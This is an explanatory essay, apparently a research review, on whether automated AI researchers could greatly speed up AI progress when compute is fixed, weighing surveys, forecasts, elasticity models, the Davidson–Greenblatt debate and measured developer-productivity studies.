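Researchers know more about what limits their own projects than about how research would go over a hypothetical decade. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the respondents who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

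Respondents considered talent much more important than compute. For the project that had contributed most to their field, 90 percent rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy more or better compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute in the past two years. However, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

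A preference for hiring means that the next dollar would do more good if spent on labor, which suggests a fairly high labor elasticity in these projects. The field as a whole might not speed up as much, because teams compete for the same chips and a team that hires a good researcher may take her from another team. "Talent" in the first question also refers more to quality than to numbers. An outstanding researcher can be essential to a project even if ten additional ordinary ones would add little.

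The same respondents were less enthusiastic about adding researchers. When Gelles and colleagues asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade, 59 percent strongly agreed that more compute had, compared with 32 percent for more researchers and 31 percent for better algorithms. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, compute also came first and the other two last. For the next decade, the share for compute fell to 40 percent and the share for algorithms rose to 53 percent, but the share for more researchers reached only 35 percent, the lowest of the five factors. People who expect better algorithms to matter most therefore don't necessarily expect them to come from a larger workforce.

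Respondents were generally not worried about compute, but those who already used large amounts of it were more concerned that a shortage would limit their future contributions. Leading AI companies resemble this group far more than they do the typical academic in the sample, and AI systems would multiply their researchers' labor first. The full sample's preference for talent is therefore weak evidence about these companies, which matter most for forecasts. The Forethought interviewees named waiting for experiments as the main limit at such companies.

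### Forecasts of acceleration from automated research

Some surveys ask directly what would happen if AI systems did the research. All three AI Impacts surveys included the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Each time, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 33 percent of respondents considered it likely or quite likely to be correct, and 46 percent considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

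A tenfold acceleration can be consistent with a loss of only 25 percent from halving the number of researchers. With a constant elasticity of 0.42, progress becomes ten times as fast once labor has grown about 260-fold, and automated research could supply far more labor than that. However, the argument concerns technology in general and doesn't rule out AI systems designing better chips or helping to build more of them, so agreeing with it is not a prediction about fixed compute.

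In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked about a more precisely defined event. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The study defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts were not mainly AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had research experience in machine learning.

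The median expert gave this event a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Participants then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely rose, to 20.5 percent. Assuming good results on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, since many participants already expected AI systems to achieve them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

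The pilot did not hold compute fixed, so a large enough buildout of physical compute could raise effective compute and cause the acceleration without automated researchers. But both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster, and they considered improvements made after a model's initial training the most likely source of a rapid acceleration. Their forecasts are therefore mostly about software, with compute growing at roughly its usual pace.

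Under that condition, with compute growth unchanged and the same illustrative growth rates as before, software progress would have to become about 5.7 times as fast for effective compute to grow three times as fast on the logarithmic scale. The two-year period must also end before 2029, so it has to begin by the start of 2027. Someone who expected automated research to produce an enormous speedup from 2028 onward would still have given the event a low probability. A forecast of 20 percent is therefore compatible with a belief that abundant labor would greatly accelerate AI research.

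METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants seem to have interpreted the concepts differently. The forecasts can't be used to calculate a labor elasticity, because participants didn't say how much research labor the AI systems would add.

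## The case that fixed compute keeps the speedup small

Some researchers and economists expect even an enormous increase in research labor to speed up AI progress only modestly if compute stays fixed. They argue that companies already have more ideas than they can test, and that the most valuable ideas tend to need the largest tests.

### The queue for experiments

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that a leading company spends billions of dollars on clusters for experiments, while a researcher earns between a few hundred thousand and a few million a year. If chips stood idle because a company lacked ideas or the time to code them, it would hire more researchers or engineers, who cost little compared with idle chips. Companies should therefore already employ enough people to keep their chips busy, and adding more would mostly lengthen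 the queue of experiments waiting to run. The article also cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who said on a podcast that its Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that".

Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers propose 400. If it doubles its staff and they propose 800, it still runs 100. It gains only if some of the new proposals are better than the ones it would have run anyway and it can recognize them before testing them. An Inference Magazine article makes the same point about hiring a single person, who needs chips that the company's best researchers would otherwise use. An AI system would get no experiments if its ideas were 90 percent as good as theirs, but would get some if they were 105 percent as good. According to the article, automated researchers would therefore add little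 until their research taste exceeds that of the best people, after which their effect could be much larger. The copies in Forethought's interviews have only the abilities of the people they replace, so by this argument most of their ideas would never be tested.

The article also argues that faster coding would not help much. Douglas describes researchers who have long lists of ideas and spend much of their time working out why something failed, and the article infers that writing the code for experiments is a small part of the job. But diagnosing failures also takes labor, and with more labor a company could learn more from each experiment, so his description supports the queue argument less than it first appears to.

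The article itself points out that better automated tests offer one way around the queue, because they would make each experiment more informative. Researchers need quick tests to tell whether a change has improved a model, but good ones have become hard to write. People who write them expect that AI could do much of this work, although long and difficult tests also take compute to run.

### Experiments near the frontier

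A company could also shorten the queue by making its experiments smaller. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that this would help much, because he thinks most important software innovations take experimental compute to discover and also seem to work only at large scale. One well-known error shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data, which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected in 2022 with the Chinchilla rules. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two sets of rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger scales. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the original models, but they also found two mistakes in method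 that more careful work might have caught without more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also try to explain an earlier estimate that the compute language models needed to reach the same performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from small models and measured how much more training the models then needed. These innovations together gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate from the literature that methods they had not tested added less than another tenfold. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale from about 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments, and they extrapolate it to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. In total they can account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla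 rules, the two innovations whose value depends on scale.

If this is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms would not have appeared without larger training runs. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large scales are extrapolations. The experiments also give some support to the opposite view, because the transformer was already about eight times as efficient in small tests and its advantage grew regularly enough to extrapolate. Researchers with plenty of time could look for its successor in small tests too. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so efficiency at small scale can improve a lot, at least once researchers know which methods to use.

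Extrapolating from small experiments may not remove the compute bottleneck, though. Whitfill and Wu allow for such extrapolation in their count of near-frontier experiments. If researchers can predict results at the frontier from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But the number of useful experiments rises only once, and is then fixed again. For research to keep accelerating, added labor would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. Experiments that must run near full scale would also still take weeks or months.

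Forethought objects that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it has not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell. Defenders could cite Gundlach and colleagues' finding that larger training runs made existing methods more valuable, which would have kept measured progress steady even if researchers were finding fewer new methods. Nobody has separated the effect of larger training runs from that of new methods well enough to settle the point.

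### Complements and a ceiling on the pace

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the economic version of the argument, which is the one Forethought mainly replies to. It treats research as a product of cognitive effort and experimental data. If these are complements, the labor limit applies, and a company near that limit can speed up further only by adding chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so a company that stayed at the limit without adding chips would gradually slow down.

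Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI wrote that this value is low enough to end a software-only acceleration before efficiency has improved tenfold. Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. When it tried to reconstruct the figure, giving labor and compute equal weights, it got a maximum pace about six times today's. A maximum pace is different from a limit on total improvement, because a company that worked at six times today's pace for several years could improve efficiency far more than tenfold. The tenfold claim must therefore also depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

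The article offers two other pieces of evidence. First, among the software fields it considers, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters, but the article acknowledges that it does not show whether labor could replace compute. Second, programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the work in research without causing an explosion. This is evidence about how one research task limits another, but only indirect evidence about experiments. Epoch AI calls all of this evidence low in quality but still considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default, because complements are common elsewhere in the economy.

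Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ directly from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. On this basis they put σ at about 2.6, which means that compute and labor are good substitutes and that fixed compute puts no ceiling on the speedup.

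They got the opposite result when they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages because frontier models grew so quickly, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This gave an estimate of −0.1 for σ. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor would add nothing without extra experiments.

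This second estimate is the best direct evidence for a low limit on the speedup, but it uses the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu applied OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of research to training compute to all four companies in every year, so they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

### Experiment compute as the only input

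The strongest form of the view leaves labor out altogether. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and two coauthors assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is experiment compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the returns to more experiment compute. Researchers do not appear in the equation, so 900 times the labor would give no speedup. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

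They apply this to METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that AI systems complete with 50% success. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute had grown at roughly constant rates for years. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly, and on that projection they forecast that AI systems will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

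They leave out labor for simplicity and because compute is plausibly the main bottleneck. They call this assumption contestable and point out that it rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so their forecasts apply only until such an explosion begins. They also tested the model on two families of language models, but the test provides no evidence about labor, because it concerns how training compute affects time horizon, and other models would predict the same result.

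The paper's appendix adds researchers to the model through a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so leaving out labor makes little difference while a company's staff grows about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did. It would matter more if labor suddenly multiplied, because the extended model puts no ceiling on the speedup from adding labor. Its labor exponent is 0.67, so with a λ of 1, ten times the labor would at first make algorithms improve almost five times as fast. The exponent comes from Ho and Whitfill, but they estimated 0.67 for compute, so the appendix seems to have switched the exponents for labor and compute. With 0.33 for labor, the same tenfold increase would roughly double the pace.

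### Today's shortage and the ceiling

Much of the case depends on researchers' accounts of waiting for chips. Like the survey answers about having half the researcher effort, these accounts describe only today's mix of labor and compute, so they don't show how much a company could speed up its research if it had hundreds of times the labor and reorganized around it. In a CES function, Douglas's remark about the Gemini program is consistent with a ceiling on the speedup of 1.8 times when ρ is −0.4, about 26 times when ρ is −0.1, and no ceiling when ρ is 0. The remark was also a casual estimate, and part of the fivefold gain could come from training larger models rather than from running experiments.

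The best reply is that forecasting the effect of a particular increase in labor does not require knowing the ceiling. If labor and compute are complements, each addition of labor makes compute scarcer relative to labor, so the labor elasticity falls as labor grows. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe bottlenecks as elasticities that weaken when a complementary input runs short. At fixed compute, the labor elasticity is then highest today, so the power law from the first section gives an upper bound on the speedup. If ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast, the compute elasticity is about 0.7. If ten times as much of both inputs would raise the pace at most tenfold, the labor elasticity is 0.3 or less. Ten times the labor could then at most double the pace, and 900 times the labor could raise it at most about eightfold. The average of about 5 in Forethought's interviews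 is within the eightfold bound.

The bound holds only if the inputs are complements and the added labor resembles today's. Much better researchers might find uses for compute that nobody has thought of, and Epoch AI accepts that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research. Erdil writes that his arguments are not very strong, and that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed. In April 2025 he gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. With a labor elasticity of at most 0.3 and no added compute, a tenfold speedup would take at least 2,000 times today's labor.

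## The case that added labor speeds progress manyfold

Other researchers think that abundant labor could make AI progress at least ten times as fast, even with fixed compute. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument in comments on the essay and in a later note. Both accept that companies are short of compute for experiments, but they think a company with far more labor would find ways to need less of it. They also think it would be a strange coincidence if labor stopped helping just above today's level.

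### Ways around the queue

Davidson expects a company with abundant labor to design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop them early and speed up every layer of its software. Forethought's interviewees had already described several of these gains. Early stopping is the simplest example of labor replacing compute. Suppose seven of every ten experiments are visibly failing after a fifth of their planned run. A company that stopped all seven then would save 56 percent of its compute and could run about 2.3 times as many experiments. Someone would have to watch each run and judge whether it could still recover, and companies now have too little labor to do that.

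Faster software also frees compute. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Halving the time would take about 70 successive cuts of that size, but a company with hundreds of thousands of researchers could look for them throughout its software at the same time.

The CES function treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, so progress hits a limit if compute doesn't grow. Davidson thinks progress may depend more on the strongest link, because there are several routes to better AI and a company needs only one that works. It could extrapolate from small experiments, build better scaffolding around existing models, or have AI systems write training data. Each route has its own ρ, and a company would move its labor to the most favorable one. Suppose scaffolding contributes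 a tenth of today's progress and needs almost no experiments. If added labor sped up that contribution a hundredfold, total progress would be about eleven times as fast, even if nothing else sped up. The argument fails if the chosen route runs out of improvements, which could easily happen to scaffolding once the model inside it stops improving.

Factories have few such alternatives. A washing machine factory has nothing like a small-scale experiment, and it would gain much less than an AI company from optimizing every step. Davidson therefore gives little weight to the manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI used. He adds that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, and cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that a firm that suddenly gets more workers is short of equipment at first, but later invents methods that suit its new mix of labor and capital. Inventing those methods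 can take people years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because a company would also have to test its new research methods, and those tests might involve long experiments.

Unlimited researchers could do a neural network's calculations in their heads and so simulate experiments without chips, an example Davidson tentatively credits to Greenblatt. Labor can therefore replace compute completely in principle, so there can't strictly be a fixed limit on how much added labor speeds progress, but the example has no practical use.

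Part of the expected speedup comes from better researchers rather than more of them. Economic estimates of ρ compare different numbers of workers and don't account for workers becoming smarter or faster. Davidson reports that Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of 6. The gain over today would be smaller, because companies already have their top employees and presumably rely on them for the most important decisions. Even so, if quality has a large effect, the estimates from Forethought's interviews are too low for superhuman researchers, because the copies in those interviews have the same abilities as the people they replace.

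For these reasons Davidson considers a labor limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labor and compute, this puts ρ between about −0.2 and 0. He bases these limits on his own reasoning about possible gains and on conversations with AI researchers, so they are judgments, like the interview answers. They are also more optimistic, since in his range of ρ, 900 times the labor gives a speedup of 10 to 30, while the five interviewees averaged about 5. Much of the gap could be explained by different units, because the interviewees considered all AI progress, with compute growing as usual, and Davidson's limits apply to software progress. At the growth rates used earlier, software progress would have to become about ten times as fast to make all progress five times as fast.

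### Slower researchers and the same chips

In his main argument, Greenblatt imagines a world with today's compute in which only one person, Bob, works on AI. Bob is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If someone in Bob's world used the CES function with Epoch AI's value for ρ, they would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about four to six times as fast. But today's companies already progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would, without any superintelligent researchers. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the current amounts of labor and compute are in balance, whatever they are.

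Greenblatt's second example is an AI company that has OpenAI's resources but employs only aliens. They think ten times more slowly than people, and their best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt thinks this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, he argues, a company whose employees all thought ten times faster than people and matched the best human researchers should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. He writes that it would be surprising if the returns to faster and better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue similarly. They expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and take this as a reason to think automation could speed up progress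 substantially.

However, if labor and compute are complements, losing labor slows progress more than adding labor speeds it up. The table applies the CES function with equal weights.

| ρ | Slowdown with a tenth of the labor | Speedup with 10 times the labor | Slowdown with a hundredth of the labor | Speedup with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 51 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 26 | 3.9 |
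| −0.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 17 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |

Someone can therefore agree that a company with a hundredth of the labor would be 26 times slower and still expect less than a fourfold speedup from a hundred times the labor. Greenblatt's examples don't contradict this view, but they make it hard to explain why the benefit of more labor should drop off right around today's level, since the speed of human thought has nothing to do with how many chips a company owns.

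Greenblatt's guess about the aliens is a strong claim. In the table's cases, thinking ten times more slowly would slow progress three- to sixfold, so the aliens' lower ability would have to account for the rest of a tenfold slowdown.

### Three imagined companies

Greenblatt and Lifland make this argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) by describing three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

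| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like leading companies today after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

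NormalCorp represents a leading AI company a few years from now. The different time periods represent how fast the researchers think. Researchers who think 50 times more slowly get about a week's worth of work done in a year, and those who think 50 times faster get 50 years' worth done. Companies with longer periods have fewer chips, so total compute stays the same. Readers are supposed to ignore side effects of this setup, such as AutomatedCorp's ability to run a single experiment for decades.

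The authors guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If so, AutomatedCorp should progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is around 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but doubts that AutomatedCorp would be much faster has to explain why the two cases differ.

The workforce shrinks only fivefold from NormalCorp to SlowCorp but grows fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The authors chose these unequal factors because the parallel penalty probably gets worse as a workforce grows. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, each is equivalent to changing the workers' speed by about a factor of 3. One commenter on the note thought the difficulty of dividing and managing work made a speedup of 10 more likely than 20. Greenblatt answered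 that even with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest he had heard of, having 50 times the workers would be worth about a fivefold gain in speed, in addition to the 50-fold gain from each worker being faster.

Other asymmetries are harder to correct. People take time to start a task and to switch between tasks, so a single week is probably worth less than a fiftieth of a year. This makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. The companies also differ in how researcher quality changes, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to the level of the best. Raising everyone else could matter less than losing the best if a few outstanding people make most of the important decisions.

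Another commenter's more basic objection was that SlowCorp would struggle to use its 625,000 H100s per researcher, because AI research has developed around a very different ratio of labor to compute. A world that had always had so few and such slow researchers would have automated much more of its experimentation and might use compute in ways we haven't invented. SlowCorp would do better in that world than in ours, so the slowdown from having less labor would be smaller, and so would the speedup inferred by symmetry. The commenter still expected that SlowCorp to be slower than today's companies but could not guess by how much. The objection applies less to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers would have plenty of time to reorganize their work.

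AutomatedCorp is also further from today's conditions than its chip count alone implies. The authors assume that by the time it exists, algorithms will be so efficient that about 100 H100s could train a model comparable to GPT-4 in a week. Running the researchers would take a fifth of the company's compute, and the rest would be enough for more than four million such training runs a year. Even very small experiments could therefore involve fairly capable models.

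The guesses are closer to the case for a small speedup than they seem. Measured in worker-time alone, AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labor as NormalCorp. The previous section derived an upper bound of 0.3 on the labor elasticity from Sholto Douglas's remark about Gemini. Under this bound, that much labor could speed up progress by a factor of about 10 at most, which matches the lower figure. The best guess of 20 is higher than this bound allows, but the bound covers only labor that resembles today's, and AutomatedCorp's workers are also better.

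### Whether slower researchers would want more compute

Davidson replied to Greenblatt partly on behalf of the people they both disagree with. If compute is a bottleneck for us but was not one for the slower aliens, the aliens would not have time to write the code for all the experiments their chips could run. They would therefore not ask for more chips, whereas researchers at today's companies do. This shows that we are not in the aliens' position, and the speed of human thought could, by coincidence, be close to the point where extra labor stops helping much.

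He made the same reply about Bob, whose employer would probably pay nothing for more compute because Bob can't use what he already has. Today's companies pay very high salaries to top researchers and also keep buying chips, so more of either input still seems useful. Davidson therefore weighted labor and compute equally in the formula, though he considers that only roughly right.

The reply succeeds against the most extreme version of the symmetry argument, in which nothing distinguishes our situation from the aliens'. But it does not show that the limit on how much added labor can speed up research is low, because researchers would want more compute whether unlimited labor could speed up their work threefold or a thousandfold.

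Davidson himself doubted that the aliens would be satisfied with their chips. They could search automatically through many network designs or run every experiment at full scale, which both take a lot of compute and little thought. Evolution produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with almost no cognitive labor. If more compute would still have helped the aliens, a shortage of compute today doesn't indicate that labor has nearly stopped helping. He called the alien example probably the strongest argument against a low limit, though someone could still insist that extra compute would be worthless to the aliens.

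Economic incentives partly explain the coincidence. A company can hire people until another dollar spent on salaries does as much good as another dollar spent on chips, so the number of researchers should stay roughly in balance with compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of its water, but only a little more with a hundred times as much. However, they point out that companies can't pay to make people think much faster, or hire researchers much better than the best ones available. The wheat argument is therefore better at explaining why companies don't hire ten times as many people than why faster or smarter researchers wouldn't help.

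Time could also limit progress. If experiments have to run one after another and can't be shortened, progress might level off below ten times today's pace even with unlimited chips. Forethought's earlier report on automated AI research treats the months needed to train each new generation of AI as an obstacle separate from limited compute. Davidson doubted that this would prevent a tenfold speedup. He thought a formula with such a limit would have to start flattening just above today's level, and that in other sciences it would imply that expanding research beyond a certain size is pointless, which has never been true in practice. Still, Greenblatt's main objections to the CES function don't address limits on time.

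### Compute that grew faster than staff

History provides a more direct test, because compute has grown much faster than the workforce. Greenblatt estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold, or only about a hundredfold after adjusting for quality and the parallel penalty. Compute had therefore grown roughly a million times more than effective labor.

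If labor and compute were strong complements, one of them should have had almost no effect on AI progress in either 2012 or 2025. With a substitution parameter ρ of −0.4 and equal weight on labor and compute in 2012, one percent more compute would have raised the pace of progress by only 0.004 percent in 2025, and companies would have had no reason to keep buying chips. If the two had equal weight in 2025 instead, extra researchers would have been almost worthless in 2012. Neither fits how companies have behaved. With a ρ of −0.1 and equal weight at the start, one percent more compute would still raise the pace of progress by 0.2 percent after compute per unit of labor had grown a millionfold, which is easier to believe.

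Davidson accepted this argument against the simple version of the CES function and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if compute itself is the input. But the calculation depends on a rough estimate of labor. If programming tools made each researcher far more productive over those years, effective labor grew faster than Greenblatt assumed and the imbalance was smaller.

The rising ratio of compute to labor also doesn't by itself show that one can replace the other, because chips became much cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.6 for σ accounts for this change in prices and supports Greenblatt's argument.

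The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which Davidson defined in his comments as experiments that use 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. Training runs grew so quickly that he guessed companies could run slightly fewer of these experiments than a decade earlier, while effective labor grew about tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4, this would lower the labor elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.28. It seemed realistic to him that experiments had become scarcer but more labor would still help. This version also explains why companies kept spending more on chips, since they needed far more compute just to run the same number of experiments.

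It also undermines the essay's objection that progress should have slowed as the number of near-frontier experiments fell. If effective labor grew tenfold while the number of experiments stayed about the same, the same formula implies that research output more than doubled. That is compatible with steady progress, particularly if ideas were also getting harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu found some support for this version. Adding the size of training runs to their regression lowered the estimate of σ to about zero, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. However, the drop could also be due to the weak data behind the second estimate.

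Greenblatt questioned whether "near-frontier" is a sensible category, since the frontier keeps moving. If researchers could learn only from experiments near the scale of the final model, past algorithmic progress would be useless for much larger systems, yet companies still use the transformer and other old innovations. Davidson answered, like one of Forethought's interviewees, that some ideas may be impossible to test on small models. He doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have led to tool use or reasoning models. His argument is good for models that small, but weaker for AutomatedCorp, which could run its small experiments on models like GPT-4.

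Greenblatt also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final training run of 10^25 operations, about a thousandth of what it might otherwise use, and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set the company back by the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, the loss would be about six years, but a company progressing ten times as fast could make up either loss within eight months. Davidson agreed that the strategy was plausible. It would fail if smaller training runs could not produce AI systems capable enough to be worth the trade.

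By the end of the exchange, neither defended a low limit based on raw compute, and Davidson thought even the limits of the near-frontier version were unlikely to matter before a tenfold speedup. They had no measurements of how much researchers learn from experiments at different scales, so they could not rule out a limit soon after a tenfold speedup.

In the essay, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At a normal rate of threefold a year, that is more than ten years of software progress. The low end of his range matches Erdil's 10 percent chance of a tenfold acceleration, though Davidson's event is more demanding. Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion.

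## The case for measuring speedups instead of asking about hypothetical ones

Davidson and Greenblatt couldn't check their guesses because they were arguing about hypothetical companies. But AI systems now do some of the research at real companies, so forecasters can study the effect of that labor before asking anyone to imagine 900 times as much. Greenblatt argues for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He considers uplift at AI companies one of the most relevant measures of how close they are to automating research, and thinks better data could settle disagreements about it. He tentatively expected AI to be able to take over coding in about four years, but would shorten that to about 1.3 years if he came to believe that AI had already made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

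Cunningham and colleagues also favor measurement. They argue that nobody knows the formula by which people, AI systems and compute combine to produce research, but that even without it, it may be possible to measure how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable.

### Gains in speed, value and progress

People who report an uplift may be describing different quantities. In an example from METR (2026), a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half writing code changes, which take five hours each. An AI tool then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The work she used to do in a day now takes 4.8 hours, a 1.7-fold speedup. If she still divides her day evenly, however, she now finishes four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, a 3-fold speedup. METR also assumes that the value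 of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, and by that measure the gain is about 2.2-fold.

METR shows that the gain in value lies between the two gains in speed if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. People who compare how long their current work takes with how long it would have taken by hand will therefore tend to overstate the added value. The gap is largest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her a week by hand, although her project hardly needs one.

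Even a correct figure for value describes only research labor. Greenblatt prefers to measure the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. This is a gain in serial speed, so it is worth more than multiplying headcount by the same factor. How much it accelerates AI progress still depends on compute.

### Perceived and measured speed

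In late 2024, the *AI 2027* forecasters asked four frontier AI researchers how much AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress across their whole company. The answers were about 1.1x to 1.2x. By March 2025, the forecasters had heard figures from 1.05x to 2x. They suspected the answers were too high, because people underestimate how much smaller the gain in progress is than the gain in labor that produces it. At least two respondents seemed to have confused the two gains.

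These answers were still opinions, and an experiment the following year showed that such opinions can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a 39 percent reduction in time, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

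The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as usual, but their real pace was about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, and most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. The error in perception may be more general, though its size could change as the tools improve.

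In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new ones 4 percent less, but neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more likely to decline or hold back tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

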